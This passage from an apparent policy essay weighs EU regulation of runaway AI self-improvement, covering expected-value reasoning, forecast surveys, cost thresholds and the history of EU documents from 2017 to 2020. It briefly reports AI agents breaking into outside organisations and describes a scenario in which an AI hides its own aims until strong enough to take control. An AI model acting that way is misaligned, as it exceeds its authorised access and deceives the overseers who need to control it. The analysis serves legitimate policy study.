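*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the standard example of such an absurdity. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, because the more the man promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can grant any number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

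Critics see the same trick in requests for money to prevent an AI catastrophe, including Boucher's "very small chance" argument to the European Parliament. But the mugger wins only because he can raise his offer without limit. The sum for the EU cannot exceed €1.35 quadrillion, so preventing a threat with a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being real would be worth about 14 cents.

Counting future generations removes the ceiling on how bad extinction could be. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine factory open and so prevent human extinction. The descendant gives this a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives on average. The stranger points out that every action, even the choice of supermarket, slightly affects the risk of extinction,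 and that these effects would outweigh all ordinary reasons. This is a good reason for a parliament to leave hypothetical future people out of its calculations, although doing so treats extinction as no worse than the deaths it involves.

Another reply, which Price makes and many published estimates support, is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. This is incomplete, because what matters is how likely acting is to make a difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* illustrates this with another story. God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that the stranger can change the result is negligible, so the offer is still a mugging. The EU can do more than a person in an alley, because AI companies want access to its market, though the leading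 ones are based elsewhere. A commenter on the essay adds that a measure intended to reduce the risk could also increase it. For example, a public programme to build safer models might speed up the AI race.

People also often act on small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* estimates that failing to look before crossing a road adds a risk of being hit of roughly eight in a million. A person who crossed once a day for sixty years and never looked, because each risk was so small, would have about a one-in-six chance of being hit. A government that ignored every one-in-a-million risk would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

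Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of choice has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for a minute chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory recommends turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories allow someone to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Legislators don't have to settle this, because ordinary safety policy deals with one-in-a-million risks, which are ten billion times more likely than the mugger's magic.

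### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

A sceptic could reply that the real risk is far below one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why very low figures deserve less trust than they seem to. An argument for safety gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. The full probability has to include the possibility that it is flawed:

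P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, which contributes 1% of 1%.

The same reasoning applies to claims of impossibility, such as Bentley's. If his argument is sound, the risk is zero. But if there is a 1% chance that it is unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is still one in ten thousand.

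Serious mistakes are not rare, even when experts know that lives depend on their work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper faced the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. But people could only observe a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed this gap. When the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, they still found the risk negligible.

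Courts face this problem when someone asks them to stop an experiment. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below one in 10^40. That figure alone doesn't make the risk safe to ignore, because the chance that somebody made a mistake in deriving it is vastly greater. The physicists had several separate arguments, though, and each covered the case in which another failed.

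Independent arguments can greatly reduce the uncertainty. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. In the example above, the total risk would fall to about two in a million. But Bentley's appeals to Turing's theorem and Rice's theorem are not independent, because both assume that a system can improve itself only if it can be certain that a change is an improvement.

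The method's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part. Setting that risk at one in a million instead of 1% would leave the original figure almost unchanged. Legislators should also apply the correction to alarming arguments. Someone who is 99% sure of disaster should lower that figure to allow for errors in the argument.

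### Why published forecasts disagree

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from below 0.1% to 80%. The most carefully collected ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group that regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first surveys. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the results of a survey in May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years.

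AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed a broader group of AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the project's fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. Respondents were asked to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In November 2026, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported on a survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a similar question about the years before 2050.

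| Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| FRI's experts, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Extinction or a similar loss of power, with no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg | Extinction or a similar loss of control before 2050 | 60–80% |

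The first two rows leave out a future in which machines take control and let people live, and they include disasters unrelated to self-improvement. So none of the rows gives the probability of the scenario under dispute. Other respondents in the Nordic survey thought the risk was low, and some thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

FRI reports medians, the middle answer when all answers are put in order. A legislator who gives every expert equal credence should instead use the mean to calculate expected value, because the median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%.

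Who answers also distorts the results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. If the other 90% would have given 5% on average, the overall mean would be about 6% instead of 18%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many of its questions presupposed an existential threat. But researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to build its list.

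Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive differ by decades, largely because definitions differ. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts for a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance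 that it doesn't happen this century, so the experts' overall chance of it by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

As of July 2026, the dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were much earlier. They were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI that passes a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for a stricter version that must also do physical tasks such as assembling a model car. The AI Futures Project relies more on extending trends in measured ability. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Häggström recommends, AI goes badly wrong before the end of this decade. People who extend recent trends usually expect earlier dates than people who expect unknown obstacles to slow progress.

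Some evidence suggests that experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The forecast date in AI Impacts' main question was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 a year later. Forecasters who had taken account of everything they knew would not keep revising their forecasts in the same direction. FRI's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. However, being wrong about software tasks does not show that the experts are wrong about catastrophe.

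In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody can calculate them from past frequencies. Price replies that safety engineers often have to work with experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The engineers' estimate was useful even though neither group had thousands of launches to base a figure on.

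These forecasts are best used to establish a range. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters, finds none especially reliable, and concludes that they neither establish nor rule out an early arrival of AGI. A policy that makes sense only at a probability of 80%, or only at 0.08%, has little evidence behind it.

### Fat tails and how much to spend

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same difficulty in climate policy. He pointed out in 2009 that planning for the most likely outcome can be a serious mistake when probability falls too slowly as outcomes become more extreme, which statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing €1 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Each possible loss then adds €100 million to the expected loss, so a loss of €1 quadrillion matters as much as a loss of €1 billion. If each tenfold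 larger loss were a hundredth as likely, the €1 billion loss would account for about 90% of the expected loss, and a planner could almost ignore the larger ones.

Weitzman showed that if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail and the loss has no limit, the expected loss is infinite and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. Other economists replied that a limit always exists, which for runaway AI would be the loss of everyone. Nobody knows how fat the tail is, so Weitzman's result can't determine how much to spend, but it gives legislators a reason to ask about the worst cases as well as the likely ones.

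Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation, estimates how much spending the risk could justify in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile. In most versions of his model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even with no value placed on future generations.

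For the EU, 1% of GDP would be about €180 billion a year, close to the Union's entire annual budget. The comparison with Covid is also imperfect, because governments knew that keeping people apart would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows how much AI risk €180 billion would remove or whether there are enough qualified people to fund. Jones's result depends on how effective the spending is. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised an early version of Jones's paper for its transparency but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. The paper is strong evidence that current budgets could be too small, but it does little to support any particular figure.

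The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that precaution creates risks too. Stopping a technology that would have produced better medicines can lead to deaths, so a rule of avoiding every possible harm would forbid both acting and not acting. He nevertheless supports extra precaution against catastrophes, particularly when nobody can assign probabilities to them, provided that governments count the costs of the precaution and the new dangers it brings. This approach fits runaway AI better than Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", does alone. Price argues persuasively that a small probability should make governments take a danger seriously, but how far they should go to prevent it also depends on the costs.

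### The EU's own test

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out the EU's rule for acting on dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health before the science is certain. It was written with food and chemicals in mind, but dangers to human health would also include a machine that killed people.

Before applying the principle, officials have to identify a possible harm and evaluate the scientific evidence for it. In 2002, in a case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a hypothetical risk founded on mere conjecture. In 2017, runaway self-improvement might well have failed that test. By late 2026, measurements had shown faster AI research at Anthropic, and AI agents had broken into outside organisations. This evidence makes the danger more than conjecture,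 though it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

A European Commission press release summarises the conditions a measure must meet if the principle applies. The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already in place. Officials must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data arrive. They may also decide who must produce the missing evidence.

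Compulsory reporting on automated AI research meets these conditions well. It restricts companies very little, can apply equally to European and foreign developers, and produces the data needed for a review. It also resembles the existing duties of medicine and chemical makers to disclose what they know about the dangers of their products.

A halt would be harder to justify as proportionate, because its supporters would have to show that audits, security rules and narrower limits would not give enough protection. It would also need a review date and a list of findings that would end it. Without these, a halt meant to last until the evidence improved could become permanent, particularly since it would stop some of the research that might improve the evidence.

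Who must supply the evidence matters especially here. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but the Commission may decide, case by case, to require the producer to prove that it is not. In AI research, there is a good argument for moving at least part of the burden to the companies, since they hold the data and Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence from public view. But requiring a developer to prove that its next model could never escape control would go too far, because no test could prove that and the requirement would amount to a ban.

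### How long preparation takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against providers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, more than five years later. If another law took as long and work on it began in December 2026, regulators could enforce it from about the spring of 2032.

If the strict Metaculus date is right, that leaves about half a year. If FRI's experts are right about 2050, a parliament could start in 2044. But 2050 is their median date, so planning for it means a 50% chance of being late. By the experts' figures, if AGI arrives this century, there is a one-in-four chance that it arrives by 2039. To be ready in the other three-quarters of cases, a parliament would have to start by about 2033, and to be safer than that, earlier. If lawmakers waited for the first unmistakable sign of a one-year take-off, a law that took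 five years would come four years after the take-off ended.

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal powers. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It could do this because export controls already existed. A parliament can similarly create a power before it is needed and specify when officials may use it. If the danger never appears, the government will mainly have spent time drafting the law and employed a small staff to keep the power ready.

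Expertise also takes time to build. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), tests European policies against five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off. It recommends twenty that do well in all five, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. It warns that Europe could not build such capabilities fast enough during a take-off, so they would already have to exist. Because the method favours policies that are useful in every future, it tends to leave out measures that would matter only in a take-off, even when they are worth having as insurance.

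### What probability each measure needs

A measure is worth its cost if

p × s × V > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, s is the share of that risk the measure removes, V is the value of the loss and C is the cost. The table uses the earlier figure of €1.35 quadrillion for V. The costs are rough assumptions for five years and serve only to show how far apart the measures are. The last two columns give the smallest probability at which each measure breaks even.

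| Measure | Assumed cost over five years | If it removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small public monitoring unit | €100 million | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 1.35 million |
| Compulsory reporting and outside evaluators | €1 billion | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 135,000 |
| Unused emergency powers, with tools to pause particular research | €2 billion | 1 in 6,750 | 1 in 67,500 |
| Speed limits on automated AI research | €90 billion (0.1% of GDP a year) | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,500 |
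| A halt to the most advanced AI development | €900 billion (1% of GDP a year) | 1 in 15 | 1 in 150 |

FRI's forecasts allow a rough check. They concern a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, so the loss could be a tenth as large and the required probabilities ten times as high. Monitoring that removed 1% of the risk would then require a probability of 0.007%, well below the 0.08% that FRI's experts give for 2030 even if AI progress is slow. Reporting and evaluators would require 0.074%, just below that forecast. Emergency powers would require 0.15%, which is above the slow-progress forecast but below the 1% that the experts give for rapid progress.

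Speed limits would pass only if progress were rapid and the limits removed about 7% of the risk or more. A halt would have to remove two-thirds of the risk at the same 1%. A worldwide halt that inspectors could verify might do that. A halt in the EU alone would not, since most of the leading developers work in the United States and China. It could even increase the danger if the work moved to less careful companies, and in that case no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

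Someone who accepts the 10% median from AI Impacts would reach a different conclusion about a halt. At that probability, and assuming the full loss, a halt would need to remove only about 0.7% of the risk to be worthwhile. But the 10% estimate has no time limit and the halt lasts five years, so the halt could mostly postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Monitoring can pay for itself even if the catastrophe never comes. On these assumptions, a needless halt would cost €900 billion. If better information lowered the probability of a needless halt by 1 in 9,000, it would save €100 million on average, which is the whole cost of the monitoring unit. So even someone who thinks runaway self-improvement is impossible has a reason to support monitoring if they fear that a frightened parliament will ban AI research.

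The cost of a halt could be much more than 1% of GDP if AI were about to make economies grow at unprecedented rates. "The AI Dilemma", an essay that extends an earlier model by Jones, cites a tentative 30% chance that growth exceeds 30% a year for at least a decade this century. It uses the model to examine how much existential risk people should accept in return for such growth. The case for accepting a high risk weakens when the essay adds other sources of growth and the option of pausing to work on safety, because a pause would only delay most of the benefits.

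The number of times a risk is taken matters as well as its size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for continuing AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly below one-half. A regulator that approves models one at a time would need to limit their combined risk and count the releases it had already allowed.

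## European documents from 2017 to 2020

In 2016, when there was little evidence that AI could take over AI research, European institutions began to discuss machines that surpass human intelligence. Over the next four years they produced a parliamentary resolution, an advisory opinion, a collection of essays, a set of ethics guidelines, a White Paper and a long study for members of Parliament. None of these could bind a company. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose an EU law, which Parliament and the national ministers in the Council then amend and adopt. But the documents could influence what the Commission proposed, so it matters how they discussed runaway self-improvement and what, if anything, they recommended doing about it.

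### Parliament's resolution on robots

Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, drafted the resolution for Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. In her May 2016 draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, she wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" (Delvaux, 2016). If people did not prepare, this could pose "a challenge to humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps to its ability "to ensure the survival of the species". The passage was a recital, one of the lettered reasons that precede a resolution's numbered requests.

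The European Parliament's list of amendments from that October shows that several committee members disliked the recital. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the forecast and cut everything about control and survival. Notis Marias, from Greece, proposed adding "to some degree" after the claim that AI could surpass people. Delvaux herself proposed replacing the reference to a few decades with "a long-term perspective".

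Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. In the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the recital now acknowledged only "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This wording combined Delvaux's longer horizon with Voss's cut.

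| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| What could follow | Loss of control, perhaps a threat to human survival | Nothing stated |
| Long-term economic promise | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" | Removed |
| Robots that become self-aware | Mentioned as a possibility | Removed |
| Research on risks | Programmes with a short-term check on their results | Research into possible long-term risks and opportunities |
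| Human control | No demand among the general principles | People must have control over intelligent machines "at all times" |
| A European agency for robotics and AI | Parliament calls for one | Parliament asks the Commission to consider one |

Members removed both the promise of unbounded prosperity and the threat to the species, so they seem to have objected to speculation in general more than to warnings. But they strengthened their practical requests on long-term risk, asking for research into it as soon as possible and for safety evaluations that complied with the precautionary principle before new technology reached the market.

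However, another recital stated that rules on liability, transparency and accountability "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics", which would have made it hard to act on the results of that research. Runaway self-improvement would happen within that process, so a law drafted on this principle could have dealt with a robot that injured a customer but not with an AI system designing its successor in a company's data centre.

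In 2017, Parliament used Article 225 of the EU Treaty, which lets it ask the Commission for a proposal, though the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. Members asked for a law on legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a period that ends between 2027 and 2032. Metaculus's current forecast date for a "weakly general" AI falls within that period, and its date for the stricter version is a few months after the period ends.

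They started with civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes damage. The press focused mainly on their suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". The Commission responded on 16 May 2017. The National Law Review described its initiatives on product liability, product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. These took up the parts of the resolution that concerned products on or near the market. According to The Parliament Magazine, the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, recognised the report as crucial on the legal questions.

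### The Economic and Social Committee's opinion

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups, advises the EU's law-making institutions. On 31 May 2017 it adopted a non-binding opinion on AI on its own initiative. The committee identified 11 areas in which AI raised concerns for society, including superintelligence, safety, privacy, work and warfare.

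The committee called for a "human-in-command" approach, under which people would keep control of machines at all times. It also wanted a European ethical code, and standards for AI like those for "food and household appliances". Such standards work well for a finished product with known hazards. An inspector can check whether a kettle's handle gets too hot, and the kettle won't change afterwards. An AI system that helps to build its successor presents a different problem, because the successor is the dangerous product and does not yet exist at the time of inspection.

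The European Economic and Social Committee (2017) also opposed legal personality for robots and AI, arguing that it would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard. If a machine were liable for the damage it did, its maker would have less reason to make it safe. This argument has become more relevant since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, because denying AI legal personality keeps responsibility with the companies that ran the agents.

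### The STOA workshop and the essays that followed

The workshop of 19 October 2017 was the first of these events where people argued about runaway AI at length. Its title was a question about whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal who sat on the STOA panel, requested the workshop because she wanted experts to inform any future legislation. Eva Kaili, the Greek social democrat who chaired STOA, opened it by urging the EU to take the lead in thinking about new technology.

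*Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) summarises the panel discussion. Bentley and Häggström disagreed about whether AI could ever threaten humanity. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, thought AI's effects would depend on how well people shaped its development. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, of Mainz, rejected the choice between optimism and pessimism and proposed that governments treat AI as a risk-management problem.

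The four panellists then wrote essays, which the European Parliament published on 26 March 2018 as an "in-depth analysis" consisting of opinion pieces. A disclaimer states that the essays do not necessarily reflect Parliament's position. Boucher (2018) announced the collection in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* and stressed that the panellists had been free to argue on their own terms. He also included an endorsement from Pinker, who thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "barely grounded in reality".

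Giménez Barbat's foreword comes closest to a recommendation from a politician. She wrote that it was essential to resist the temptation to legislate on problems that do not exist. She thought humanity's ancient tendency towards pessimism made people oppose technical progress and imagine that a superintelligence would inevitably turn against them. She cited Bentley for the view that the existential threat is a myth, and described AI as mathematical algorithms limited to finding patterns.

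Her rule is sensible if somebody has already established which problems exist. The essays in the collection by Bentley and colleagues disagree on that point, and the foreword sides with one contributor. It also makes the opposing view easier to dismiss by presenting it as the claim that a superintelligence would inevitably turn on humanity, when Häggström's argument requires only a small chance of that.

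Legislators sometimes have good reasons to forbid things that nobody has done. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, although no one had yet cloned a person. But scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep four years earlier, which showed that the technique worked in a mammal. There was no comparable demonstration for self-improving AI in 2017. Giménez Barbat could fairly have argued that a binding rule was premature, but that would not have been a reason to ignore the subject.

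### What Metzinger wanted from the EU

Metzinger's essay was the only one of the four written mainly as a list of requests to the EU. He wanted the EU to adopt a charter on AI quickly and then promote a global one. He also proposed that it ban research on offensive AI weapons and any research that aimed to create conscious machines or risked doing so. He thought such machines might suffer, possibly in very large numbers.

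A European ban could move the work elsewhere. Boucher and Lawrie report that Metzinger wanted international cooperation and a global code of ethics partly to keep controversial research from going to countries with fewer ethical concerns.

Metzinger thought technology was moving faster than political institutions could respond. The request most relevant to a rapid take-off was his call for the EU to invest in new forms of governance that could react and enforce rules much more quickly. This was more modest than the bans he proposed, and it would have been useful whether or not self-improvement ever happened. Eight years later, Chan and colleagues based much of their case for early preparation on the same difference in speed.

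### The expert group's ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed Metzinger to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which gave him a chance to influence the Commission directly. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil-society groups. It published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018 and a final version on 8 April 2019, which companies were not required to follow.

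The draft contained a short passage headed "Potential longer-term concerns". In a note, the group said the subject had been highly controversial among its members and asked the public for comments. The passage listed artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and unsupervised, recursively self-improving AGI as examples. It described these as unlikely and probably in the very distant future, but said they could do great harm.

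In the final version, the group wrote that certain critical long-term concerns "can be hypothesized" and moved the examples from the main text to a footnote. The footnote lists AGI and superintelligence but not recursive self-improvement, and adds that many people believe such concerns "to be unrealistic". Readers of the final version therefore learn that some people worry about very capable machines and others don't, but not which process the group was worried about in the draft.

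The group's final text did include a useful call for "regular assessments of these topics", because the possible effects were so large and the developments so uncertain. But the group did not suggest who should carry out the assessments, how often, or what findings should lead to action. One official with a small budget could have started within months, but without a named person or a deadline, nobody was responsible if no assessment appeared.

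The guidelines' checklist for developers covered control more practically, with questions about whether a system had a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether a self-learning or autonomous system had additional oversight. These are good questions for a company about to use an AI system, but they would be less useful to one whose researchers had come to depend on thousands of agents, because pressing a working stop button would also halt the company's research.

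Metzinger criticised the guidelines on the day they came out, in an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He accused the group of "ethics washing", meaning that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or prevent effective laws. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control.

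Metzinger said that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair and a former Nokia president, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives then insisted on removing the term "red lines" too. The published text refers to "critical concerns". Metzinger called the result lukewarm and short-sighted, and complained that it ignored long-term risks. He counted only four ethicists among the group's 52 members. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

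This is one participant's account of a negotiation he lost. The two versions of the guidelines support his claim that the group weakened its language, but they don't show that companies caused the change to the passage on longer-term concerns. Many university researchers in 2019 also thought AGI unrealistic. His third red line would have been hard to apply. Hardly anyone fully understands how a large neural network reaches its answers, so a strict ban on AI that people cannot understand would have covered many harmless products. A ban limited to systems that people cannot control would have targeted the danger more closely.

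### The White Paper

The Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. A White Paper sets out plans for legislation and invites comments, so this document was not binding either, but it mattered more than the others because the Commission could turn its own plans into a legislative proposal. The White Paper does not discuss AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement.

The main idea of the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence was to concentrate new rules on "high-risk" uses of AI. In general, a use would qualify if it was in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and was also risky in itself. An AI system that helped to diagnose cancer would probably qualify, but one that scheduled hospital appointments would probably not. Some uses, such as recruitment and the remote identification of people by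 their faces, would count as high-risk in any sector.

This test leaves out automated AI research almost by design. A laboratory that uses a model to improve its next one isn't treating patients or running a power station. It may not have sold the model, and there may be no outside users whose rights the model could affect. The danger in the runaway scenario comes from what a system can do and what its developer asks of it, but the Commission classified AI by the sector and purpose of its use.

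Two parts of the White Paper touch on the problem. The Commission recognised that software updates and machine learning can change a product after it goes on sale, which may invalidate earlier safety checks. It also proposed human oversight for high-risk uses, including the ability to intervene and switch a system off, for example with a stop button in a driverless car. Both ideas could have extended to AI research, but the Commission applied them only to products in use.

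### Boucher's study for Parliament

Philip Boucher's June 2020 study for STOA treats the scenario more carefully than any of the earlier documents. It was background material for members and staff, and he alone was responsible for its content. He organised his argument so that readers could tell existing AI from AI that might never exist, which many writers on the subject fail to do.

Boucher divided existing AI into two waves: programs that follow rules written by experts, and programs that learn from data. He placed everything beyond these in a speculative third wave. He wrote that AGI "is not possible with current technology" and would require at least one substantial change of approach. He accepted that the step from AGI to superintelligence might look like a formality, but thought that reaching AGI would be extraordinary.

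He described two forms of runaway AI. In one, a system develops its own aims and hides them until it is strong enough to pursue them. In the other, it keeps the aims people gave it but pursues a badly defined task with disastrous results, as in the paperclip story, for which he cited Häggström. He wrote that today's AI "presents no such risks". A page earlier, however, he had written that dramatic scenarios in general, even if very unlikely, would have effects so serious "that they demand at least some reflection and preparation".

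These statements are consistent because the first two concern the technology of 2020 and the third concerns technology that might come later. Boucher also separated present and future problems in his recommendations. He thought governments had to deal with the effects AI was already having and examine where it might go, and that these tasks were related but should be treated separately.

Boucher's judgement about "current technology" would go out of date, and he gave readers no way to tell when it had. He did not suggest a probability, a date for a new review or any signs that the risk had become more serious. He called for preparation and explained why it was needed, but did not say what to prepare. His study offers over 100 possible measures under 21 themes, including liability, competition, skills and the language people use to discuss AI, but none of the themes is AGI or loss of control.

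Boucher also recognised that too much caution could do harm. The first challenge on his list was the "underuse" of AI, which could come from bad investments or from deliberate limits based on fears that later proved unjustified. He admitted that it may be unclear even in hindsight which decisions caused underuse. It may also be unclear which precautions worked, because nobody sees the accidents they prevented.

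### How his predictions have aged

Boucher's timing was unlucky, because OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, a few weeks before he finished. GPT-3, a language model, could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Boucher's examples of language technology were predictive text on phones, suggested replies to emails and virtual assistants that could book a table.

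| Boucher's claim in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's abilities "do not generalise well to other tasks" | Wrong for language, programming and much office work, but still largely true of robots |
| Recognising an unfamiliar animal from two or three photographs, with the help of general knowledge, is a speculative ability | General-purpose models can do this |
| AI that combines this power with clear explanations of its decisions is speculative | Still true, since developers cannot reliably explain how their models reach an answer |
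| AI needs far more information than people do in order to learn | Still true of training |
| AGI will probably remain speculative for many years | Disputed, because people use different definitions |
| Today's AI presents no risk of running away | Reasonable in 2020, but METR now calls the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models low, which is a weaker reassurance |

Boucher's claim that AGI would need a change of approach is harder to judge. He defined AGI as intelligence in a wide range of contexts, and the leading models of 2026 arguably meet that definition. Developers built them from methods that existed when he wrote, but have since added new kinds of training and given the models tools. The claim is difficult to refute because he never specified how large a change would be needed, so someone could count those additions as a new approach and say he was right.

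Boucher warned about forecasts of this kind in a footnote to the study. He cited a 2014 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075. He mentioned the criticism that Bostrom, who co-wrote the survey, expected progress too soon. But he also noted that in 2014 Bostrom had thought a program might beat the world champion at Go within a decade, and that it had taken three years.

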